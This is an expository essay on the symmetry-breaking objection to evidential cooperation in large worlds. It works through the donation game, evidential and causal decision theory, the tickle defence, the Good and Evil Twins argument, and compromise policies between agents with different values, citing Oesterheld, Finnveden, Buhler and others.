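# The symmetry-breaking objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

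## How correlated decisions could support cooperation between distant agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea in decision theory that an agent has reason to help value systems other than its own, even when the agents who hold those values are too far away to notice or return the help. A large enough universe contains other agents who reason much as it does, so its choice is evidence about theirs. If it decides to help them, it should expect more of them to decide to help it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea as "multiverse-wide superrationality" (MSR). The *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a list of work on the subject, gives MSR as the older name.

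An agent ordinarily knows its own values and situation. According to the symmetry-breaking objection, once it knows these, its choice is evidence only about agents who share both, and the agent has nothing to gain by trading with them. The strength of the objection depends on how the correlation between decisions works, which is easiest to see in a game for money.

### The donation game

In Oesterheld's version of the game, a game master writes to 20 people who cannot communicate with one another. Each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect). Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the player who chose it $5. They play once, and each cares only about how much money they get.

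| Other players who answer C | Payoff from C | Payoff from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5 |
| 10 | $20 | $25 |
| 19 | $38 | $43 |

In every row, D pays $5 more than C. Game theorists say that D dominates C, meaning that it is better whatever the others do. But if all 20 players answer D for that reason, each gets $5, whereas each would have got $38 if all 20 had answered C. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

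The game goes back to a real one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) ran among twenty friends for a June 1983 column in *Scientific American*. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter hoped they would all cooperate, and he argued for this by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If there is likewise one rational answer to his letter, all rational players will reach it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players "superrational" when they are rational, rely on one another's rationality, rely on one another's relying on it, and so on. Cooperating on these grounds has since become known as superrationality.

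Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. This result doesn't affect the argument's logic, but it is evidence against the premise that bright people facing the same letter will all reason their way to the same answer. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He found himself inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then defected, because defecting pays more when six or seven others cooperate. He had used his inclinations as evidence about the others, but he did not treat his final decision as evidence about them.

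Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity. Suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you, in identical surroundings, and that they decide deterministically. Then there is no possible world in which you answer C and a copy answers D. Now suppose the copies differ slightly: one has forgotten a childhood memory, and another reads the letter in Arial instead of Times New Roman. You can no longer be certain that all 20 answers will match, but it remains very likely. It becomes less likely as the players differ more in ways that affect their reasoning. "Correlation" here describes what one player should believe about another. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, a record of their choices would show no statistical correlation.

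### What evidential and causal decision theory advise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes this as "Choose the action with the best news value." Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes.

Write P(C|C) for the probability a player gives to another's cooperating if she herself cooperates, and P(C|D) for the probability she gives to it if she defects. With 19 others each able to send her $2, EDT values the two answers as follows:

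Value of C = 38 × P(C|C)

Value of D = 5 + 38 × P(C|D)

C is better when the gap between the two probabilities is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. The gap is 1 between exact copies and 0 between people whose choices reveal nothing about each other, in which case D is better by $5.

A follower of CDT uses the same probability p in both lines, because her letter cannot change anyone else's. She compares 38p with 38p + 5, so D pays $5 more whatever p is, even against exact copies. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent and her perfect psychological twin who receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. The CDT agent defects because her action will not affect her twin's. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating with the twin, as EDT does. Superrationality therefore does not depend on EDT alone, though the reasoning is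 easiest to write down in EDT.

Copies are an extreme case, and a usable gap can arise without them. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a $1 million payment to the other. At the last moment, each can replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Both come from a population in which a fraction q would cooperate. Alice does not know q, and her own decision gives her one more observation from that population. Suppose her prior knowledge is equivalent to 2a earlier observations, split evenly between cooperation and defection. Her probability that Sue cooperates becomes (a + 1)/(2a + 1) if Alice cooperates and a/(2a + 1) if she defects. The gap between these probabilities is 1/(2a + 1).

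At Neal's stakes, a gap of just over 0.001 is enough, so EDT tells Alice to cooperate as long as she knows less about how similar people choose than about 1,000 earlier cases would have taught her. The donation game requires a much larger gap. On the same assumptions, a player should still cooperate if her knowledge is worth six earlier cases, but should defect if it is worth eight. A player's choice is evidence about what similar people choose because she is uncertain about their choices, and the symmetry-breaking objection targets this dependence on uncertainty.

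Neal sides with CDT. He argues that if embezzlers are paired at random from a single population, those who cooperate end up on average $1,000 worse off than those who defect. He allows that cooperators might do better on average if the population consisted of groups with different rates of cooperation and everyone were paired with someone from their own group. He would still defect in that case, since nobody controls which group they belong to. An evidentialist will reply that control is irrelevant, because Alice does not know which group she is in and her choice is evidence about it.

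This is an old dispute, which Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* identified with the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a small, visible sum. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both sums, as CDT advises, and about 20% would take only the closed box. People who would take both don't need the symmetry-breaking objection, because they already reject the evidential reasoning that ECL depends on. The objection matters to people who accept that their own choice can give them reason to expect cooperation from others, but doubt that it still does when the others have different values.

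### How large the benefit must be

With two players the condition for cooperating takes a simple form. Each can either secure a benefit b_own for herself or give a benefit b_other to the other player. Their positions mirror each other, so b_other is also what she receives if the other cooperates. For an EDT agent:

Value of cooperating = b_other × P(C|C)

Value of defecting = b_own + b_other × P(C|D)

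Subtracting the common term and dividing by the gap, cooperation is better when

b_other > b_own / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

In Oesterheld's illustration, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 given that the first agent cooperates, and 0.2 given that it defects. The difference is 0.6, so the other agent must gain more than 5/3 of what the first gives up for cooperation to be worthwhile. With perfect correlation the difference is 1, and the other agent only has to gain more than the first gives up. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the other agent must gain more than 50 times as much as the first gives up, and if they are equal, no gain is large enough.

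The formula relies on the two agents being in symmetric positions. When agents have different resources and options, it is no longer obvious which act counts as cooperating, and it becomes hard to say what anyone's choice is evidence of. Oesterheld suggests that all cooperators adopt a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of their individual utility functions, and that each maximise it in its own region.

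### From the game to a large universe

Superrationality has little application on Earth, because people usually have much better evidence about how others will behave than their own decisions could provide. Oesterheld says that even a letter like Hofstadter's would not persuade him that his answer all but determined everyone else's. His case for taking the idea seriously depends on cosmology. If the universe is vast or infinite, or if there are many universes, then a great many agents who think about problems like this one as we do probably exist beyond the reach of any signal. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes their situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma in which they cannot communicate and nobody could enforce an agreement between them.

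A large enough number of agents makes up for weak correlations between their decisions and ours. Suppose, as Oesterheld does, that 99.99% of agents' decisions do not correlate with ours, and that each of the remaining agents is only one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. If there are a billion of these correlated agents, we should expect 10 million more cooperators if we cooperate than if we don't.

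To show how such agents could help one another, Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. With her next effort, she can either raise her own utility by 1 or raise by 100 the utility of agents elsewhere who care about other things, for instance by founding a society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science. A distant agent cares most about art and about how interesting things are. Her world already contains most of what could interest her, but it also contains a great deal of misery (people in wars and other crises, wild animals, animals in blood sports), much of which she could relieve with little setback to her own aims.

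If each attends only to her own values, both spend their efforts where they achieve least, and both would do far better by helping each other's values. Neither will ever learn what the other did, but if the two think alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence that the art lover helps too. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the two-player formula requires a gap of only just over 0.01. These figures assume that one can compare utilities between agents, which Oesterheld grants is difficult.

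The example also assumes that both agents care about what happens in places they will never see. Someone who cares only about her own experiences or her own planet gains nothing from what others do in another galaxy. Agents must also be able to work out roughly what the others value and have some power to promote it.

### Alike in reasoning, different in values

In the donation game, copies make ideal partners. They are certain to choose alike, and they still have something to offer each other because each wants money in her own separate account. In ECL, copies have nothing to offer each other. A suffering reducer who cares about suffering wherever it occurs wants exactly what her copy wants. If she promotes art instead of reducing suffering, her copy does too, and the universe is worse by both their standards.

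ECL requires a partner who is enough like oneself for the two decisions to correlate, but whose values differ enough for there to be gains from trade. Exact copies meet the first condition but not the second.

Treutlein states the second condition formally. He gives every agent a type, which consists of its values and its empirical situation. A compromise benefits agents of a given type if their expected gain from the cooperation of other types is at least as great as their expected loss from the compromises of their own type. Each gain or loss is weighted by the probability that another agent has the type in question. An agent certain that all others share its type puts all the weight on the losses, so no trade is possible.

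Oesterheld argues that some agents reason about decisions as we do but have different values, because a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals, not what those goals should be. Twenty pure sadists who played the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. He also observes that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations are important in decision theory, though their values differ significantly. These points answer the worry that everyone who reasons well about decisions will converge on the same values and have nothing left to trade, and they make it likely that agents with similar reasoning and different values exist. They don't settle whether an agent's choice is still evidence about such agents once it knows its own values.

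*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) uses a toy model to show how much depends on the correlation between agents' decisions. Of a million agents, 10,000, including you, share your values, and you are neutral about the values of the other 990,000. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents, of which 3 cents serves your values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

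If you defect, you get your own dollar and can expect about $20 more from like-minded agents who defect with you, for a total of $21. If you cooperate, you can expect about 20 like-minded agents and 990 others to join you, which at 3 cents each comes to about $30. In a population this large, the comparison depends on the ratio between the probabilities for the two groups, and shrinking both in the same proportion hardly affects it. If the probability for like-minded agents stays at 0.002 and the probability for the others falls below about 0.0007, defection becomes the better choice. If the probability for the others is zero, cooperation is worth 63 cents and defection $21. The symmetry-breaking objection amounts to the claim that this probability is zero for an agent who knows its own values.

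## Why learning one's own values and situation may break the correlation

The symmetry-breaking objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent gains from ECL only if her helping other value systems makes it more probable that agents with different values will help hers.
2. When she decides, she knows her own values and situation, and she should judge each option by its expected value given everything she knows.
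3. Given that knowledge, her choice is evidence only about agents who share her values and situation.
4. Therefore she has no evidential reason to help other value systems.

Defenders of ECL accept premise 1. Oesterheld writes that if our decisions did not correlate with those of agents whose values differ from ours, we would not need to cooperate with them, except to solve coordination problems. Premise 2 is ordinary EDT, but an updateless agent would reject it because she follows the policy she would have committed to before learning the facts.

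The objection depends mainly on premise 3, which EDT does not imply. The premise is also stronger than a critic needs, since ECL could fail even if an agent's choice were weak evidence about agents with other values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

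Oesterheld comes closest to the objection in a short passage on the worry that one correlates only with very close copies, who would mostly share one's utility function. His other remarks on harmful knowledge concern different cases. Knowledge of one's own values, of one's position relative to the others, and of the others' choices can each undermine cooperation in a different way.

### Reasons that other agents do not share

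A fact screens off a correlation between two events when, once you know it, one event no longer gives evidence about the other. Wet grass is usually evidence of rain. But as Oesterheld points out, if you know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn, the wet grass is no evidence that it has also rained.

An agent's reason for acting can have the same role as the sprinkler. Oesterheld's rule is that if X is your only reason for doing something, your doing it is no evidence about how agents who are unaware of X or indifferent to it will act. For example, if Anna bandages her right arm to stop it bleeding, she should not conclude that people in general are likely to bandage things.

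Supposed refutations of non-causal decision theories often attribute silly inferences of that sort to the evidential reasoner, and Oesterheld uses this rule to answer them. He also uses it to show a limit of superrationality. If your 19 fellow players in a donation game all make fun of superrationality, you learn nothing about them from cooperating on superrational grounds.

The objection substitutes the agent's values for X. A suffering reducer who helps an art lover ultimately does so because she expects this to reduce suffering, which the art lover does not care about. If that is her only reason, her choice is no evidence about the art lover's choice.

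A player's reason for adopting a policy can easily depend on who that player is. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would do best if he defected while everyone else cooperated, so he considers the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to adopt this policy. If Dennis's attempt to make an exception for himself is evidence of anything, it is evidence that another player, Dana, is trying to make an exception for Dana.

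CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a hypothetical value system called Straightforwardism, whose priorities most other value systems already share. Its followers are tempted to work out the compromise crudely, because a crude compromise favours popular causes, and they expect everyone else to be equally crude. But followers of Complicatedism, a hypothetical system with unpopular priorities, don't have this temptation and are more likely to be overcautious.

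In both examples, the reason refers to something specific to the agent. The objection works only if the same is true of the suffering reducer's reason, but a more abstract description of her choice might not mention suffering at all.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists themselves appeal to screening off when they answer the best-known counterexamples to EDT. In a medical Newcomb problem, an act is a symptom of a condition that the agent cannot affect. Oesterheld takes an example from Yudkowsky in which a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but it is also a sign of having the gene.

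Suppose, using invented proportions, that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. Someone who treats her own act as evidence will put her risk of death at about 81% if she chews and 20% if she doesn't, so EDT seems to recommend giving up a protective habit. But suppose the gene works by producing a craving for gum. She notices the craving, and this alone raises her probability of having the gene to 90%. Whether she then chews doesn't change that probability, so her risk is about 81% if she chews and 90% if she doesn't, and EDT recommends chewing.

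This is the tickle defence, named after the felt desire, or "tickle", that precedes the act. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, credits forceful versions of it to Eells (1982) and Ahmed (2014). Fallenstein gives a version for AI systems, in which such a system would know its own utility function and, after taking that into account, would choose correctly in problems of this kind. The defence seems to be a problem for ECL, because if knowing one's values removes the evidential force of an act in the medical case, it should seemingly also do so when the act is helping distant strangers.

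The two cases differ, however. The gene affects the choice only through the craving, so once someone has noticed the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. An agent's values are inputs to her reasoning about whether to cooperate, and she can know those inputs without yet knowing what she will conclude. Hofstadter's schoolchildren, for example, know that they have to divide 507 by 13 before they know the answer, and until they have worked it out, each child's result is still evidence about the other's.

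In the same way, a suffering reducer can know exactly what she values and still be unsure whether the argument for ECL is any good. When she decides, she learns something about what people who think about the argument as she does will conclude. According to Oesterheld, the correlation in the medical case comes from a cause acting on the decision, while in superrationality it comes from the similarity of two decision algorithms and may be viewed as logical.

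Self-knowledge removes some of the evidence that a person's own cooperation gives her about others. If she is unsure how generous she is, she might learn from cooperating that she is generous, and infer that others probably are too. If she already knows this about herself, she learns nothing about it by cooperating.

Premise 3 needs a loss of evidence that affects agents with different values in particular. Extending the tickle defence to the output would not provide this. If an agent introspected until she was certain what she would do, her choice would tell her nothing new about anyone, including her exact copies. By the same reasoning, she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The extended defence is therefore an argument against superrationality in general.

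### How much correlation has to remain

Even a partial loss of correlation could remove the case for cooperating. Suppose two agents with different values can each secure a benefit of 1 for their own values or 2 for the other's. Before an agent takes her own values into account, she thinks that her cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates by 0.6. By the threshold formula for two players, cooperating is worthwhile if the benefit to the other exceeds 1/0.6, or 5/3, so a benefit of 2 is enough. If she thinks, after taking her values into account, that cooperating raises the probability by only 0.2, the benefit must exceed 5, and cooperating is no longer worthwhile.

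The two-player formula leaves out what she loses when like-minded agents elsewhere cooperate with her, which Chi and Aldred's toy model counted. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a condition for large populations of this kind. When the two groups are equally numerous and in mirror-image positions, it comes to

b_other / b_own > (gap for agents who share her values) / (gap for agents who don't).

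If the gap for like-minded agents stays at 0.6 while the gap for the others falls to 0.2, the benefit to others must be more than 3 times the cost, so a benefit of 2 is too small. If both gaps fall to 0.2, any benefit greater than the cost is enough, and she should cooperate. So in a large world, the objection works only if self-knowledge weakens her correlation with agents who have other values more than her correlation with agents who share hers.

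This distinction matters for Buhler's argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). For Buhler, two agents' decisions correlate only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. Human reasoning is so sensitive to mood, and to who presents an argument, that even the same person on two different days might fail to meet these conditions. This sensitivity does little to support the objection, because it also weakens correlations with like-minded agents.

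Buhler's comparison with animal evolution is a stronger argument. Two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and separate lineages converge on the same form much less often. If agents who reason alike usually do so because of a common origin, that origin has probably given them similar values too. The comparison makes it plausible that the two gaps differ, but it doesn't show by how much. A common origin also doesn't guarantee similar values, since people on Earth share their ancestry and much of their culture but still disagree about what matters.

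### Knowing one's position

Knowledge of one's situation can undermine cooperation even among agents who all want the same kind of thing. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, the players are numbered in a long list. Cooperating (C) gives the next player down $5, and defecting (D) gives the defector $2. No. 1 has no predecessor to receive money from, and the last player can't send money to anyone. A player who doesn't know her number almost certainly has a predecessor, so cooperation pays if it raises the probability that her predecessor cooperates by more than about 2/5.

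Now suppose the players know their numbers. No. 1 has no predecessor, so she takes the $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1, the only player who could have benefited her, will defect whatever No. 2 does, so No. 2 defects as well. No. 3 reasons the same way about No. 2, and so on down the list. In a list of 100, everyone gets $2, whereas universal cooperation would have given $5 to everyone except No. 1. Oesterheld compares this to the standard argument for defecting throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the number of rounds is known.

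No. 1's choice may correlate with everyone else's as strongly as before. She defects because none of the players she correlates with can benefit her. No. 2 could benefit from No. 1's cooperation, but she already knows what No. 1 will do. No. 42's argument for defecting depends on 41 earlier decisions. Oesterheld suggests that players this far down might do better to skip that reasoning and rely on the likelihood that a predecessor in almost the same position will choose as they do. The chain of defections would also not start if No. 1 were updateless.

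Similar ladders may exist wherever some agents are much more powerful than others. In another of Oesterheld's examples, an advanced civilization comes across a primitive one and must decide whether to destroy it for its resources. If the advanced civilization doesn't know how it ranks, it has reason to spare the primitive one, because stronger civilizations may be making the same decision about it. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would lack this reason. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide partly to keep one another from learning their rank.

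### Knowing what the others choose

Oesterheld adds a devious postal worker to the 20-player donation game to show what happens when players learn about one another's choices. You write C on a postcard and take it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells you that the staff can now predict the players' answers almost perfectly, and that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate. You can still change your card.

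Your own choice can now hardly change what you expect the others to do. You will get about $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect, so defecting is the better choice under EDT. Nearly all the players defect because the postal workers have told each of them something similar. Good news would have had the same effect, since defecting pays $5 more however many of the others cooperate. Such a prediction is useful to any single player who receives it, but it harms the group when everyone receives one. Oesterheld, adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's, concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

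This is the clearest case of screening off, but it gives premise 3 little direct support. The prediction would also break the correlation between players with identical values, and in ECL no messages arrive from distant agents. But a sufficiently good theory of how those agents think could serve the same function as the postal worker. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility of distant superintelligences that already know everything about us. They may see our actions as already settled, which would leave them with nothing to influence.

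Cooperation can survive the loss of evidence about one agent. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each normally sees whether that person has paid. Alice's choice is therefore little evidence about Carol, on her right, but it is still evidence about Bob, on her left, who can send her money. This gives Alice a reason to pay to send Carol money, even though she has almost no influence over Carol's choice.

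Finnveden also distinguishes evidence about what another agent chose, which predictably reduces one's influence over that agent, from evidence about how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that she has complete influence over Bob and that she has none. Finding out which is true will move her estimate of her influence from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, but the average of these possible estimates is still 0.5. Learning one's own values could be evidence of this second kind, strengthening the correlation with some agents and weakening it with others. This would still be a problem for ECL if the correlation weakened with the agents who had something to trade.

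### Good Twins and Evil Twins

An argument from online discussions of EDT describes such a split. In it, the universe contains many agents who reason about decisions exactly as you do. Your Good Twins share your utility function, while your Evil Twins have the opposite one, so whatever they gain counts as a loss for you. You all face Newcomb's problem, and you have no idea which group is larger. Taking only the closed box is evidence that all your twins do the same and win the large sum. But the Good Twins' winnings and the Evil Twins' cancel out in expectation, so the evidence about distant agents gives you no reason to choose either way.

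It seems you should find out which group is larger. Suppose that 60% of the twins are Good and 40% are Evil, and that everyone investigates. You and the Good Twins learn that you are in the majority, and the Evil Twins learn that they are in the minority, so the two groups now have different evidence. According to the argument, an Evil Twin who hoped to make the Good Twins lose by taking both boxes would realise that her choice is no longer evidence about theirs. It now correlates only with the choices of other Evil Twins, who want what she wants, so she takes only the closed box. The Good Twins do the same.

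Agents with exactly opposite values cannot gain from trade with each other, so the story is relevant to ECL only for its claim that the correlation breaks. The break is complete because the story assumes that agents with the same evidence correlate perfectly and agents with different evidence do not correlate at all, which is premise 3 in another form. Yet both groups make the same choice, apparently for the same reason. Each agent takes only the closed box because those who still reason as she does share her values.

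## Whether agents who know their differences can still correlate

A defender of ECL can reject premise 3 without asking agents to ignore their differences. The suffering reducer knows that she wants less suffering and that the art lover wants something else. Both must still decide whether to help other value systems when doing so sets back their own goals only a little. If they decide by similar reasoning, one agent's decision is evidence about the other's.

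### Two descriptions of the same choice

Oesterheld's Dennis can know exactly who he is and still be correlated with the other players. Nobody else would think of the plan "everyone cooperates except Dennis", but the same plan phrased as "everyone cooperates except me" would occur just as easily to Dana.

Agents with different values can also share a plan for helping each other. Only a suffering reducer would form the plan "promote art in order to reduce suffering", but anyone could form the plan "promote what others value where doing so takes few resources, so that they are more likely to promote what I value". "What I value" refers to different values for each agent, just as "my payoff" refers to a different payoff for each player in the donation game.

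But an act has many true descriptions, and a critic can ask why the abstract one should determine what the act is evidence of. Oesterheld compares this to the problem of stating the maxim of an act in Kant's ethics, where whether everyone could act on a principle depends on how it is worded. He thinks the problem is less serious for correlations, because they would follow from a complete theory of how agents should form beliefs and make decisions, whereas there may be no single right way to word a maxim. However, there is no agreed theory of this kind, and he expects the correlations it implies to depend on the probabilities an agent starts with.

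An abstract description of an evidentialist's decision has to be an accurate account of how she decides. She can't simply pick whichever description brings the best news, because she has to condition on everything relevant that she knows. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* counts her own reasoning about the decision as part of that knowledge. If she decides by a calculation that only suffering reducers would make, calling the result "cooperation" doesn't make it evidence about art lovers.

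A small model with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose the suffering reducer assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the argument for ECL tends to persuade suffering reducers who think it through. If it does, each of them cooperates with probability 0.8, and if not, with probability 0.2. Her own cooperation then raises her probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, while her defection lowers it to 0.2. The probability that another suffering reducer cooperates is therefore 0.36 higher if she cooperates than if she defects.

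Let m be the probability that the argument works on art lovers if and only if it works on suffering reducers. The gap for an art lover is 0.36 × (2m − 1). If m is 1, her choice is as much evidence about art lovers as about her own kind. If m is 0.9, the gap is about 0.29. Premise 3 requires the gap to be zero, which happens only if m is 0.5, when the argument's effect on one group is no evidence about its effect on the other. She knows her own values in all three cases, so the gap depends on how much an argument's persuasiveness varies with the values of the person considering it.

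Known differences break correlations more easily under some decision theories than under EDT. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) imagines 1,000 identical, deterministic agents who each learn their own serial number before acting. The numbers don't affect the payoffs, but loops believes that functional decision theory, in the version that evaluates single acts, would still treat the agents' decisions as independent because their observations differ. Under EDT, a serial number weakens the correlation only to the extent that it might change how an agent reasons, and a number that doesn't affect the payoffs could hardly do that. A difference in values is more likely to weaken the correlation, because agents reason partly from their values.

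### Finding an act that everyone could share

The abstract choice must be specific enough to act on but general enough for very different agents to share. Oesterheld offers the heuristic of fulfilling other agents' goals whenever doing so advances those goals much more than it sets back one's own. Lukas Gloor (2018) develops an account of ECL around such heuristics. Finnveden refers readers to that account and gives as examples resolving to be more inclined to help other value systems and resolving to avoid acts that do them great harm. It is fairly clear what the counterpart of such a resolution would be for an agent on another planet, but less clear how much help the resolution calls for.

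Finnveden therefore proposes a more exact procedure. An agent looks for a joint policy that assigns an action to every agent involved. Each agent must expect to serve her own values better by following the procedure than by simply pursuing those values, counting the increased probability that others follow it too. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be easy for everyone to find independently. Since the argument for the procedure includes no details of anyone's particular situation, Finnveden thinks it plausible that one agent's decision to follow it resembles another's.

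Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Their options differ, so neither can copy the other, but both can follow a policy that tells Alice to pay and Bob to send $2.33. Suppose each thinks that following the policy makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice's expected gain is then half of $2.33, minus the $1 she pays, and Bob's is half of $5, minus the $2.33 he sends. Each expects to gain about 17 cents.

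In a large world each of them also has to consider the like-minded agents who would cooperate alongside them. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples, and both cost him $6. Many agents are in Alice's position and many in Bob's. Each agent believes that following the procedure makes agents with its own values 20 points more likely to follow it, and agents with the other values 10 points more likely. If one side can scale its contribution up or down, a deal that benefits both exists when

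(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1.

Here c_AB is the influence that an agent like Alice believes she has on each agent like Bob, and the other c terms are defined in the same way. Alice gives up l_A to benefit Bob's values by g_B, and Bob gives up l_B to benefit hers by g_A. The influence terms come to 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. The gain and loss terms come to 6, because Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. The product is 1.5, so a deal is possible. With equal numbers on each side, Bob's side would give up between two and three staples for every paperclip that Alice's side gives up.

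The deal fails if agents' influence over those with different values falls below about 41% of their influence over those who share their values. In the small model above, that corresponds to an m of about 0.7. Finnveden expects these ratios to be below 1 in most cases, since agents usually have more influence over those who are more like them.

Agents could also settle on an abstract act that leaves somebody out. In Finnveden's three-player example, two players can each press a button that gives the other $3 at a cost of $1 to the presser and $1 to a third player. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can add $1 to each of their winnings by giving up $1, but the resulting total is too small to give the first two at least $2 each without leaving the third at a loss. Either of the first two can reason, "If I cooperate with my partner at the third player's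 expense, my partner will probably do so too." This policy is as abstract as "cooperate with everyone", and it pays them better. So even if agents with different values correlate, they need not correlate on the most inclusive compromise.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that agents make the most general commitment they can, which is to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with in this way. This is meant to address the problem that agents may not even agree on what doing nothing would be. Suppose a distant agent can keep $1 and also give us $1 at no cost to itself, or keep $1 and give us nothing. We might regard the free gift as its default, while it regards giving us nothing as the default. We would then disagree about which of its acts count as cooperation. A general commitment avoids this problem if many kinds of agent would naturally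 think of it, can really make it, and are in similar situations when they decide whether to make it. The paper is optimistic about all three conditions, but it mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* questions whether agents like us can make the commitment, since intending to serve everyone's values does not make one's future self serve them. Suppose that self later takes an opportunity that is much better for many other value systems than for its own. The commenter grants that agents who decide similarly in that concrete situation will do something analogous. But the future self knows that it did not arrive at the act by maximising a compromise utility function. The commenter argues that, given this knowledge, the act is no evidence about whether the earlier self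 was committed, and so no evidence about whether others in the earlier self's position are.

People can influence their future selves in cruder ways, such as by joining communities that hold different values. The commenter is wary of these methods because they could irreversibly change a person's values because of an argument she may later reject. They also make her decision more specific to her, and so less like a distant agent's.

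This is a serious problem for someone who makes the commitment once and then relies on it. It doesn't apply to someone who works out what to do under the compromise at each opportunity and then does it, because the belief that is supposed to do the screening off would be false in her case. But she needs a reason to decide this way every time, and the only evidential reason is that doing so makes it more likely that agents with other values do the same.

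### Whether like reasoning goes with like values

ECL doesn't require every agent's choice to correlate with every other's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers the possibility that decision-makers fall into clusters and have influence only within their own cluster. This would weaken ECL only slightly if each cluster contained a mixture of values, but ECL would fail if each contained only one value system, as premise 3 in effect asserts.

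Oesterheld expects a mixture because he regards values and decision theory as largely independent. He adds that followers of EDT can assign conditional probabilities by many different mechanisms. This also supports the critic's objection, since two followers of EDT who assign probabilities differently may reach different conclusions about ECL. Oesterheld says he is sceptical of the worry about close copies, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

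*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* supports the opposing view with a thought experiment as well as the analogy with animal evolution. Suppose Alice plays two prisoner's dilemmas after lunch. One is against herself before lunch, and the other is against a superrational agent picked at random from the multiverse, whose origins are unrelated to hers. Buhler expects readers to bet that her choice correlates with her earlier self's. If shared origins explain most correlation, the agents who correlate with Alice are not a representative sample of superrational agents.

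Buhler also argues that finding some correlated agents with different values wouldn't help Alice much. They would have come to reason as she does by one of a few narrow paths, and she has no good way to work out which values those paths lead to. If she guesses wrong, she gives up something for agents who give her nothing in return. Buhler accepts that people should engage in ECL in theory, but concludes that in practice Alice's best guess at the compromise is to pursue her own values. Buhler admits that part of this case rests on intuition and defers to DiGiovanni for a better version. DiGiovanni's later scepticism covers humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences.

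Oesterheld argues, using his example of a billion agents, that large numbers can make up for weak correlations. He says this is not a bet on an unlikely outcome, and compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls.

But this leaves out the like-minded agents who also give something up when any agent cooperates. If agents with other values are very numerous, Alice gains more from their cooperation, but they gain correspondingly less from hers, so they will agree only to a deal in which each of them gives up less. Once the like-minded agents are included, the sizes of the two groups cancel out in Finnveden's inequality. Answering the objection therefore depends on the ratio between agents' influence on those with other values and their influence on those who share their values, not on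 the number of planets.

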